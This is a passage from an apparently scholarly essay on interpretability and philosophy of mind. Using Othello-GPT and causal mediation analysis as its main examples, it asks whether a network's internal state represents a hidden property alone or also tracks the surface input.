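The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but didn't solve the problem.

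These counts make the problem look bigger than it is. Two circuits count as different even if they share most of their neurons, and the same algorithm is counted again if it also fits another part of the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where rival explanations could make different predictions. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are more serious, because each score would usually be taken to show that the network uses that algorithm instead of the other, and at least one of those conclusions must be wrong.

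None of this shows that the network uses many mechanisms at once. A circuit that works alone may do little in the intact network, and two algorithms may both pass because the test is too weak to separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a different remedy for each problem. If a method is so flexible that many explanations fit, researchers should allow fewer kinds of explanation. If the network contains several sufficient pathways, they should use more varied interventions. If several explanations still fit, they should report all of them.

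Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation in their experiments by choosing the smallest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler.

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that with sufficiently flexible maps, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights. With no limits on the map, passing the test is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but may miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Training still has an effect,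 since the map needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as training proceeds. The later Othello edits are less exposed to the problem of flexible maps, because they add one fixed direction to the activations.

Allowing more than one explanation can also improve the fit. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests mixtures of algorithms on GPT-2 Small, using arithmetic and logic problems. A mixture can assign different inputs to different algorithms, and some inputs to none. An algorithm with no intermediate steps always fits but explains nothing, so the paper compares explanations on both their accuracy and how many inputs they explain with intermediate steps. At every level of accuracy, the mixtures explained more inputs than single algorithms did.

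Othello-GPT might need such a mixture. Nanda and colleagues noticed that it seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, and suggested that simple rules of thumb may take less computation by then. A mixture could explain most positions by the board and the last ones by something else. But it would still give each position a single explanation, so it couldn't describe a network that uses the board and the moves together on the same turn.

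### Arguments by elimination

The unique-cause presumption also appears in arguments about whether language models represent anything at all. People who make these arguments often present two options, memorisation and representation, and try to rule one out. They tend to neglect the possibility that a model does both.

Yetman argues that when a model can handle unfamiliar inputs, memorisation alone can't explain it, and representation is the only serious explanation left. A model that only memorised would work like a look-up table, a stored list of inputs with an answer for each, and couldn't handle inputs unlike those on the list. But Othello-GPT made legal moves after an opening that never appeared in its training games.

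Let *M* stand for "memorised associations contribute to the behaviour" and *R* for "representations contribute". The argument is then:

1. *M* or *R*.
2. Not *M* without *R*, because memorisation alone can't explain the behaviour.
3. Therefore *R*.

This is valid even if the model does both, because it never requires *M* to be false. Yetman claims only that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models and accepts that look-up sometimes does too. The missing option therefore doesn't damage the argument unless someone adds "and therefore not *M*".

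A bigger weakness is that *R* covers a great deal. Yetman considers the objection that a model might match new inputs to similar stored ones. For instance, a translation system that has never seen "kitty" might output *chaton* because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that such a system still represents patterns of letters. That reply is fair for Yetman's purposes, since Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text. But letter patterns belong to the surface input, so the argument can show that a model represents something without showing that it tracks any hidden property. Showing that takes evidence like the Othello probes and edits.

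Another experiment that Yetman describes does provide evidence about *M*. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. They then changed which name went with which code while preserving the relations between the colours. Memorised pairs would not have helped in this version, but the model scored 36%.

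If memorised pairs had contributed much to the first score, the second should have been lower. Accuracy was about a third, which left plenty of room for an extra contribution to show. Othello-GPT's success with the missing opening is less informative about memorisation, because its accuracy was close to 100% whether or not the training data included that opening. Memorisation could have contributed to its accuracy on familiar openings without being noticed, like one of the two components in the worked example.

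Some sceptics argue in the other direction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses the "memorisation challenge", which holds that language models don't represent the world because memorisation and shallow shortcuts can fully explain what they do. If the evidence shows only that a model uses shortcuts, the argument is "*M*, therefore not *R*", which is invalid unless *M* and *R* exclude each other. Leaving out the possibility that both are true therefore makes this argument fail, although it did no harm to Yetman's.

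The word "fully" strengthens the challenge, because if memorisation were enough to explain everything a model does, there would seem to be no reason to add representations. Yetman accepts this conditional, saying that representations would then have no functional role "over and above that played by the look-up table". But a redundant component can be active even when it seems to have no additional role. Even if memorisation were sufficient, we would have to look inside the model to find out whether representations also contributed.

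Goldstein and Levinstein instead deny that memorisation is sufficient to explain model behaviour, because models can answer questions unlike those in their training data. This refutes the claim that models only memorise. They also say that models do not "simply" use shallow heuristics, which does not rule out models using heuristics alongside something more sophisticated. Elsewhere they allow that language models might combine pattern matching with more sophisticated representations. They also point out that if representing something only means carrying information about it, memorisation and representation are compatible.

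One of their examples shows what it takes to rule out memorisation. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network soon got every training example right but failed on new ones, so it had memorised them. Much later in training, it learned a general method and got nearly all the new examples right too.

At various points in training, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that carried out the general method and measured what the rest could do. They also did the reverse. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the three phases they found: the network memorised answers, then built the general method while it still had the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers. During the second phase, no one could have told from the network's perfect score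 on the training examples that it contained both mechanisms.

By the end of training, there was good evidence that the general method worked and separate evidence that memorisation had gone. The second finding did not follow from the first. It also depended on how the researchers trained the network. They penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions and removes whatever is no longer useful.

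Large language models don't seem to go through such a thorough clean-up. In work the same paper discusses, Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs. The models became much worse at reciting text word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but they could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a text they were given.

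## When a property and its cues vary together, which one does the state stand for?

Even if researchers showed that the moves affect Othello-GPT's predictions only through its internal board, people could still disagree about whether that internal state stands for the board or for some fact about the list of moves. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state stands for. A state usually varies with many things at once, and most theories of content try to pick out one of them. Choosing one as the content gives no reason to think that the model doesn't track the others.

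### The distality problem

Light reflected from a cow forms a cow-shaped pattern on a person's retina, and the pattern leads to a brain state. This state varies with both the cow and the retinal pattern. The distality problem is to explain why the state represents the distant ("distal") object and not the nearby ("proximal") stimulation. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks why the state doesn't mean that there is a cow-shaped retinal pattern "instead of (or in addition to)" meaning that there is a cow. Most of the debate concerns the "instead of" possibility. For example, Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and not light waves or retinal images, and looks for a theory that gives this result.

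The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed this problem in a 1981 book on knowledge and information, which *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes. In his example, someone presses a button that closes a circuit and rings a doorbell. A listener's experience carries information about both the bell and the button, yet we say that the listener hears the bell, not the button. Dretske's explanation is that if a faulty wire made the bell ring at random, the experience would still carry information about the bell but no longer about the button. He therefore says that the experience represents the bell primarily and the button secondarily.

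But the experience carries information about the bell only because the bell makes the eardrum vibrate, so by the same reasoning the experience should stand for the eardrum's vibration rather than the bell. Dretske accepted that the doorbell test can't explain why we don't hear our eardrums.

Othello-GPT has the same difficulty. Two people could play NoMidFlip, the variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and researchers could give their moves to a network trained only on ordinary Othello. The network's state would depend on the moves as before, but it would often not match the discs in front of the players. By the doorbell test, the state represents the moves primarily and the board only secondarily. This conclusion assumes that "the board" means the physical discs. If it means the position that the rules of ordinary Othello assign to a list of moves, the moves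 determine the board whatever the players do, so the test doesn't apply.

### Perceptual constancy

Dretske's main answer to the eardrum problem relies on perceptual constancy. When a tennis ball moves away from you, its image on your retina shrinks, but the ball seems to stay the same size. Many different retinal images can therefore lead to the same experience of size. You can tell from the experience how big the ball is, but not which image occurred. Dretske concludes that the experience carries information about the ball and not about the receptors in the eye.

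Dretske makes a similar point about beliefs. If someone believes that Elmer died, the belief doesn't show whether they read about it, heard it from a friend or saw it happen. In a voltmeter, by contrast, voltage can move the pointer only through one particular chain of currents and magnetic forces, so the pointer's position carries information about every step in the chain. This is why Dretske denies that voltmeters believe anything.

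The constancy argument works for a network only if the network's state carries no information about the input beyond the hidden property. This is almost certainly false of Othello-GPT's complete state, though it might be true of the directions that probes read.

In a comment on *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, the philosopher Dan Ryder sets out a standard objection that applies even where the premise is true. The experience of the ball carries the information that some retinal image occurred out of the large set that can produce the experience, though not which one. The experience varies with "image 1 or image 2 or image 3, and so on" more reliably than it varies with the ball, because an illusion can produce the experience without the ball but not without the retinal stimulation.

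Ryder points out that the content of a state is sometimes a list of alternatives joined by "or". The concept of jade, for instance, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. This is a problem for anyone who replies that a state's content is never a long list of this kind.

### Why probabilities don't settle it

*Disjunction and Distality*, by Roche and Sober, examines whether any theory of content based only on causes and probabilities can meet two requirements. First, the theory must be able to assign a belief the content "dog" rather than "dog or distant fox", since otherwise someone who mistook a distant fox for a dog would not be making a mistake. Second, it must be able to assign the content "dog" rather than a retinal state that dogs cause. The paper tests eight simple theories and 240 combinations of them, and a theory meets a requirement if it gives the right answer under even one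 possible set of probabilities. Some theories meet the first requirement and others meet the second, but none meet both.

It is easy to see why for two of the theories. Let *B* mean that the belief occurs, *D* that a dog is present and *R* that the retinal state occurs. One theory takes the content to be whatever makes the belief most probable. Because the dog affects the belief only through the retinal state,

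P(*B* | *D*) = P(*B* | *R*) P(*R* | *D*) + P(*B* | not *R*) P(not *R* | *D*).

This is a weighted average of P(*B* | *R*) and the smaller number P(*B* | not *R*), so it can't be higher than P(*B* | *R*). The dog therefore never makes *B* more likely than the retinal state does.

On another theory, a belief's content is whatever is most probable given the belief. If many retinal states can lead to the same belief, "dog" may be more probable than any one of them, which is Dretske's constancy argument in terms of probability. But "dog or distant fox" is at least as probable as "dog", so this theory can't explain mistakes. Roche and Sober also note that "dog" may be no more probable than all the retinal states joined by "or", which is Ryder's objection again.

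### Boards and sets of move lists

In Othello the objection is even harder to escape. The lists C5 E6 F3 E3 F4 and C5 E6 F4 E3 F3 differ only in the order in which Black takes F3 and F4, and they lead to the same board. Let *S*(*z*) be the set of all legal move lists that lead to board *z*. A list belongs to *S*(*z*) if and only if the board after it is *z*. Therefore

P(the board is *z* | H) = P(the list is in *S*(*z*) | H)

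for every internal state H and every collection of legal games. The two also have the same mutual information with H. A probe that identifies the board is, without any change, a probe that identifies the set to which the list belongs. Illusions can at least separate a tennis ball from the images it usually causes, but no legal game of Othello can separate a board from its set of lists. Tests of covariation are therefore useless for deciding between them.

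If Othello-GPT tracks the board, it automatically tracks which set the move list belongs to, and that is a fact about the surface input. So the exclusive claim can only mean that the network treats all the lists in a set alike, not that it tracks nothing about the moves. We can test whether it treats them alike, and the result doesn't depend on whether we call the content "this board" or "a list in this set".

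Evidence other than covariation can still favour one description. Errors, for example, help rule out a third candidate, "one of the lists that produce this state". If that were the content, the network could never get the board wrong. But Othello-GPT's internal board is occasionally wrong, so the lists that actually produce the state for board *z* are not exactly the lists in *S*(*z*). Errors can't help us choose between the board and *S*(*z*), though, because a state that is wrong about one is always wrong about the other.

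More useful evidence comes from cases where Li and colleagues edited the network's state to represent a board that no legal sequence of moves can produce. *S*(*z*) is empty for such a board, yet the network's predictions still changed to fit it. The positions of the discs can explain why the network predicts different moves for different unreachable boards, but membership in a set can't, because the set is empty for all of them.

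Someone who prefers to explain the state by move lists could still describe it one square at a time, as "a list that leaves B4 black" together with "a list that leaves C4 white", and so on. Some list can meet each condition even when no list meets them all. This description covers the unreachable boards, but it describes discs in a roundabout way. The edits are therefore a good reason to use the board in explanations, because it gives a simpler account of what the network does. They are not evidence that the state responds to the board but not to the corresponding facts about move lists.

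### Theories based on function

Many philosophers think content depends on function as well as covariation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these "teleosemantic" theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping sounds, but only pumping is their function. On these theories, a state can misrepresent because things don't always perform their functions.

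Karen Neander applied this idea to cells in a toad's brain that become active when the toad sees a worm. On her basic theory, a state represents something if the toad's visual mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to it. Garson points out that the mechanism has the function of responding both to worms and to worm-shaped retinal patterns, since that is how it detects worms. The basic theory therefore gives the state two contents. Neander adds a rule to exclude one of them. If one candidate carries information about a second, but the second doesn't carry information about the first, the content is the second. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the retinal pattern, so the content is the worm.

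Schulte objects that Neander's rule can allow too much. In Schulte's hypothetical example, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The colour carries information about the potassium, so the rule allows the toad's visual state to represent potassium. This conflicts with Neander's view that perception represents visible surface properties.

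Dretske adopted a teleosemantic theory in 1986 and used as an example ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to oxygen-free sediment. He admits that nothing determines whether the magnets indicate the sediment or just the direction of magnetic north, because the bacteria have only one way of finding the sediment. If an animal can detect the same thing through several senses, its state need not stand for any single cue, but it might still represent "this sight or that sound" rather than the thing itself.

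Dretske's solution relies on the fact that some animals can keep learning new cues. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound and later learns to recognise their smell. Its set of cues keeps growing, so the only content that stays the same over time is the snake. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, which leaves a final, complete set of cues. Ryder adds that the content might change as the animal learns, as it does when a student learns to tell mass from weight. Garson answers that evolution selected a mechanism that responds to whatever cues the animal learns to use, rather than to any particular set.

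In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte instead requires that a constancy mechanism produce the state. He then chooses the "most natural" of the state's normal causes as its content, meaning the one with the fewest alternatives joined by "or". If two causes are equally natural, the more immediate one is the content, which makes the toad's state about redness rather than potassium. Garson thinks the naturalness rule gives the right answer but is ad hoc, because it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content.

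Other theories look at how a system uses a state. Ruth Millikan holds that a state's content depends on its "consumers", the parts of the system that can do their jobs only if the state matches the world. Nicholas Shea explains successful behaviour by the history that made it persist. That history can include learning from feedback as well as evolution, so his theory can apply to trained networks. Frogs, for example, snap at small black flying things, but they kept this habit because those things were usually flies. Catching flies is therefore the frog's task, and a frog that catches a small black pellet has failed at it.

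In Othello-GPT, the consumers are the later layers that turn the internal state into predictions. Training kept weights that predicted the next move in legal games, and whether a move is legal depends on the discs on the board. The set *S*(*z*) also predicts which moves are legal, but only because every list in it leaves the same discs on the board. The different rules give the following results for Othello.

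| Rule for choosing the content | The board or one particular move list? | The board or the set of lists that lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981): what the state carries despite varied stimulation | The board, if the state doesn't carry which list occurred | No answer |
| Neander: what the other candidate carries information about, but not the reverse | The board, because the list determines it but not the reverse | No answer, because each determines the other |
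| Dretske (1986): what stays the same as the system learns new cues | The board, because several lists lead to it | No answer once training has stopped |
| Schulte: the most natural normal cause | The board | The board, if boards are more natural than sets of lists |
| Millikan and Shea: what explains why using the state succeeds | The board | The board, because legality depends on the discs |

The "if" in Schulte's row matters because Ryder doubts that there is any objective line between disjunctive and non-disjunctive contents. A board seems simple to us because we can see one, but described only in terms of moves, it is a long list of alternatives. Explaining the network's success is a firmer basis for choosing the board, because it depends on how Othello works rather than on what seems natural to us.

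Most of these rules are designed to leave one content, and they are needed because the underlying relations usually leave several. Dretske's doorbell test instead keeps two contents and ranks them. Rejecting a candidate under any of these rules doesn't show that it has no influence. A toad's brain cells respond to worms only because they respond to patterns on its retina, so even if the cells represent only the worm, the toad can't catch it with its eyes covered.

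### Do language models represent text or the world?

The exact match between boards and sets of move lists is unusual. Text often differs from the world it describes, because people make mistakes, tell stories and mention some things much more than others. Evidence can therefore help decide whether a language model's state represents something in the world or a pattern in text.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world because they meet conditions from several theories of representation. On their account, a model's activations carry information about the world, affect its outputs, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of things outside the model, and result from a selection process in training. One objection is that nothing in the world causes a text-only model's states the way a cat causes someone to see it. They reply that cats cause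 people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model. Also, a barometer can represent a storm even though the storm doesn't cause its reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

These arguments are effective against the view that text-only models can represent only text. However, a state that meets the conditions for representing something in the world can also meet most of them for representing a pattern in text. It can carry information about which words tend to occur together, mirror the structure of those associations and affect the output, and training directly rewards predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein's case therefore allows a state to represent both. Their claim that models playing Othello don't *merely* predict the next word also allows that the models do predict it.

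*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses the way training selects a model's states to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the activations of pre-trained models, which have learned only to predict text, represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, then shifts what they represent towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of the model's answers. The paper also argues that a model can understand something about the world without its states being directed at the world.

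Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, also argues that models derive their connection to the world from human raters. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu thinks it stops being convincing when the selection is for adequate language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) treats the indirect connection through text as less of a problem, since people are often connected to things they talk about in the same way. The difficulty, according to this paper, is whether a model's functions involve particular things in the world.

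In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether models represent anything outside patterns in language. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, their answer is that fine-tuning requires models to match their outputs to the state of the world, and so could give them functions that involve the world.

The disagreement about raters is another case of the distality problem, with the raters' beliefs in place of the eardrum. A rater rewards the answer "Paris" because the rater believes that Paris is the capital of France, and believes it because it's true. The reward therefore depends directly on the belief and indirectly on the fact. Teleosemantics doesn't automatically imply that the state represents the belief, just as it doesn't automatically imply that the toad's state represents the retinal pattern rather than the worm. If fine-tuning preserves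 a state that still helps predict words and now also helps satisfy raters, a theory based on selection could give it both functions. The new content then wouldn't have to replace the old one, although the word "redirects" suggests that it does.

### Testing which correspondence a model uses

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers theories on which a state represents something partly by mirroring its structure, as a map does by placing neighbouring towns close together on the page. Language models give similar activations to the words for similar colours, so their activations partly mirror the relations between the colours. But the statistics of how people use colour words may mirror the same relations. The model might be using the match with those statistics, and its match with the colours might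 be a side effect.

Structural matches are also easy to find. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing respond to the relations between its states, and that the system's success depend on how closely those relations match the ones in the thing represented.

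There is some evidence that models' processing responds to such relations. Merullo and colleagues found that language models sometimes answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their activations. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing". Adding it usually moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible answers but had no effect in 37% of cases.

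We need to know what counts as success before we can test whether it depends on the match. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the best prediction of what people will write. Williams argues that a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of predicting text, while fine-tuning with human ratings can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

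This doesn't settle what the model's internal states represent. For example, a pre-trained model imitating someone who is bad at geography might represent the true capital and then give a different answer. If Williams is right, the argument in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* needs an extra step, because training a whole model to predict text doesn't show that each of its states represents statistics about text.

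To find out, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjusting them to match the associations between words. Researchers would then compare how much each change improved the model's performance. The experiment works only if the two structures differ. They probably do, since people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja.

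Chen and colleagues have done something close to half of this. They found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activations for city names away from the correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming each city's country. Pushing them towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already close to their best performance. Williams points out that the researchers didn't make comparable changes to the match with word associations. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although these models had only learned to predict text.

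Williams presents the experiment as a way to find out which of two competing matches the model uses. But improving either match might improve performance independently of the other, which would be evidence that the model uses both. On this kind of theory, the state could then have two contents. For Othello-GPT, nobody could use the experiment to compare boards with sets of move lists on legal games, because improving the match with one would always improve the match with the other.

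Agreement between models doesn't help much either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the hypothesis that large models' representations grow more similar because the models are all approaching the structure of a single reality. They reply that this similarity can't determine what the models represent, since models could also become similar by learning the same useful statistics. The same is true of the seven Othello models that Yuan and Søgaard aligned with one another. If they all carry information about the board, they also all carry information about which set each list belongs to.

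Yetman counts a state as representing a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The feature can belong to the environment or to the system's input, such as text, and Yetman does not favour either.

These conditions allow a state to represent both a hidden property and its surface cues, but they still exclude a lot. A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had available, but someone using the map to find their way does nothing related to the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink under these conditions. Yetman offers the conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary, so a feature that fails them might still count on other grounds. Of the accounts discussed here,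 this one fits most easily with a model that tracks both a hidden property and the surface input.

### The "logical problem" in research on animals

Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem. When a chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant rival can see, it may understand that the rival sees the food, or it may have learned to avoid food when a rival's head and eyes point towards the food. An animal can't observe seeing directly, so it must rely on visible cues such as the direction of another animal's gaze. *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes the conclusion that every "mindreading" hypothesis has "a complementary behavior-reading hypothesis", on which the animal makes the same prediction from the cues alone.

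Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that the usual experiments can't separate these hypotheses. They suggested letting chimpanzees try on two visors, one transparent and one opaque, that differ only in colour from the outside. The chimpanzees would then choose which of two people wearing the visors to beg from. They would never have seen how people behave in the visors, so they would have to use their own experience of seeing or not seeing through them. The philosopher Robert Lurz objected that a chimpanzee could instead learn that the opaque visor blocks a line of gaze, without any idea of seeing. Lurz proposed experiments in which the way an object looks to another animal differs from the way it is.

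Buckner argues in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (2014) that Lurz's approach has its own logical problem, and that the whole difficulty is a special case of the problem of distal content. If so, a cleverer experiment may rule out one set of cues, such as gaze direction, but leave a more complicated set that would lead to the same behaviour.

Andrew Whiten suggested looking for an "intervening variable", a single internal state that connects many cues to many kinds of behaviour. Suppose an animal uses four cues to judge another's attention and adjusts three kinds of behaviour accordingly. Connecting each cue separately to each behaviour takes 4 × 3 = 12 links, while connecting them all through one internal state takes 4 + 3 = 7. If the animal learned to use a new cue for one behaviour and immediately used it for the other two, that would be good evidence for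 a shared internal state.

The shared state might still stand for a line of gaze, since that also connects the different cues. The animal might also have a few direct links, such as an automatic reaction to staring eyes. Whatever the state stands for, an animal that tracks what another sees must also track the visible cues, because it has no other way to find out. Mindreading therefore depends on cues, and the two hypotheses differ over whether the animal does more with them than react.

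Buckner notes that the researchers don't agree on what makes something a representation, and recommends that they either confront the disagreement or stop describing their question in terms of representation. Avoiding the term is easier with a network than with a chimpanzee, because researchers can give Othello-GPT the move lists C5 E6 F3 E3 F4 and C5 E6 F4 E3 F3 and compare its predictions without first agreeing on what its internal state represents.

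## What further evidence would show that the input is not also tracked?

Comparing Othello-GPT's predictions after two move lists that lead to the same board is a good first test of the exclusive claim, but neither result would be decisive. If the predictions differed, the moves might still affect the output only through the internal board, because the network could have represented the board incorrectly after one of the lists. If the predictions matched, a direct route from the moves to the output might still exist but make no difference for those two lists. Researchers can learn more by changing the internal board and the moves separately.

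An experiment of this kind supports the exclusive claim only if these assumptions hold:

1. The test cases separate the hidden property from its cues.
2. The intervention changes the hidden property and nothing else.
3. The intervention changes every copy of the hidden property.
4. The edited state is one that the model could reach on an ordinary input.
5. No direct route remains, so changing the surface input makes no difference while the hidden property stays the same.
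6. The search for a direct route could have found one.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the cause is the surface input, the mediator is the internal state that carries the hidden property, and the outcome is the model's output. The total effect is the change in output when the input changes and the mediator changes with it. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had with the new input.

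These definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the mediator only takes values it would have had anyway. For a "controlled" direct effect, the researcher holds the mediator at any value they choose. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

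As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Let Y be its score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". With Dallas in the prompt and Texas in the internal state, Y is +6. With Oakland and California, it is −6, so the total effect of changing the city is 12 points. If researchers keep Dallas in the prompt and change only the internal state to California, Y is −3. If they change the prompt to Oakland but hold the internal state at Texas, Y is +3. Therefore

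indirect effect = Y(Dallas, Texas) − Y(Dallas, California) = 6 − (−3) = 9,

direct effect = Y(Dallas, Texas) − Y(Oakland, Texas) = 6 − 3 = 3.

In this imaginary model, a quarter of the total effect is direct, so the exclusive claim is false. Someone who looked only at the answers might still conclude that the model ignores the city once it has worked out the state, because the answer changes to Sacramento when only the internal state changes and stays the same when only the city changes. The real Claude 3.5 Haiku also switched to Sacramento when researchers replaced Texas with California, which is compatible with a direct route of this size.

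### How interaction and saturation can hide a direct route

The two effects add up to the total in this example because changing the city makes the same difference whatever the internal state is. This isn't always so. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only while on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold the patient's aspirin at zero, its level before the treatment, but it does have one if we hold the aspirin at a higher level.

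The table compares the original example with two other imaginary models.

| City in the prompt | Internal state | The routes add up | The city matters only with California | The score can't go beyond ±6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Dallas | California | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| Oakland | Texas | +3 | +6 | +6 |
| Oakland | California | −6 | −6 | −6 |

For the model in which the city matters only with California, changing the city while holding Texas fixed has no effect. Researchers who ran only that test would find no direct route, but changing the city while holding California fixed lowers the score by 6. There is also a warning sign in the totals. Changing only the internal state lowers the score by 6 and changing only the city does nothing, yet changing both lowers it by 12. The discrepancy is the interaction,

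Y(Dallas, Texas) − Y(Dallas, California) − Y(Oakland, Texas) + Y(Oakland, California),

which is −6 for this model and 0 for the other two.

Saturation is harder to detect. In the last column, the internal state contributes 9 points towards its own capital and the city contributes 3, but later layers cap the score at 6 in either direction, so all four results match those of a model with no direct route. Researchers can detect the direct route only by weakening the internal state's contribution. With an internal state halfway between Texas and California that favoured neither capital, Dallas would give +3 and Oakland −3. Researchers should therefore hold the mediator at several values, including weak ones.

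Interactions also occur in real networks. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store together and then John hands someone a drink. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and one attention head helps the model by copying "Mary". Restoring this head's normal output in a run on altered text raised the right name's lead over the wrong one by 2.58 points. Replacing the head's output in a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29 points. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would think the head hardly mattered.

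They also derive a formula for the interaction,

INT = *δ*ₘᵀ *H* *δ*ᵦ,

where *δ*ₘ is the change in the head's output, *δ*ᵦ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and *H* measures how far the later layers' response departs from a straight line. If the changes are small or the response is nearly straight, there is little interaction. For a grammar task in which the two prompts differed by one word, both ways of measuring a head's effect ranked GPT-2 small's heads in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.996). For the task with Mary and John, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

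Interaction can be small even in that task. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tested all four combinations for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, but the median of each run's largest change was 17.4%. The test set the later head's output directly, so it didn't cover how the earlier head would have changed that output.

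### The exclusion restriction in statistics

Statisticians make a similar assumption when they use an instrumental variable. During the Vietnam War, the United States held a lottery to decide which men to draft first. Economists can use the lottery numbers to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings, provided that the numbers affected earnings only through service. This condition, called the exclusion restriction, would fail if, for example, men with unlucky numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft and earned more as a result.

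The lottery number corresponds to the surface input, military service to the hidden property, and earnings to the output. Economists assume the exclusion restriction to estimate the effect of service. Inferring the exclusive claim directly from the inclusive one reverses this reasoning, because it treats an effect of the hidden property as evidence that the input has no other effect on the output. An effect of military service on earnings would not show that lottery numbers affected earnings only through service.

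Economists usually have to defend the restriction with background knowledge, because they can't fix a man's service record and then change his lottery number. Pearl notes that measuring a natural direct effect in this way would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. But researchers can run a network on the same input as often as they like and overwrite its internal state each time, so they have much less excuse for assuming the restriction without testing it.

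### Separating the property from its cues

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) had BERT choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The right verb depends on the subject, "boy", but the nearest noun is "keys". If the two nouns always matched in number, a probe for the subject's number might partly read the number of the nearest noun. To check their edits, they therefore trained probes on a sample of sentences in which the two nouns' numbers varied independently.

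Testing the exclusive claim requires inputs that share the hidden property but differ in as many cues as possible. For the question about capitals, these could be prompts that name different cities in Texas. For Othello, they could be move lists that reach the same board through different openings and lists that swap two moves.

An experiment can detect only the cues it varies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two ways of altering the sentences about Mary and John: swapping the names, which still left one name repeated, and using three different names, which removed the repetition. GPT-2 small has four heads, called induction heads, that help it detect the repeated name. When the altered sentences had no repeated name, one of these heads ranked second among all heads by the effect of replacing its output. With swapped names, none of the four would have ranked in the top 26, because the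 original and altered sentences both repeated a name.

Comparing prompts that differ very little keeps the interaction small and makes the effects easier to interpret, but it leaves more cues untested. Using these comparisons together with comparisons of prompts that differ more is better than relying on either kind alone.

### Changing all of the property and nothing else

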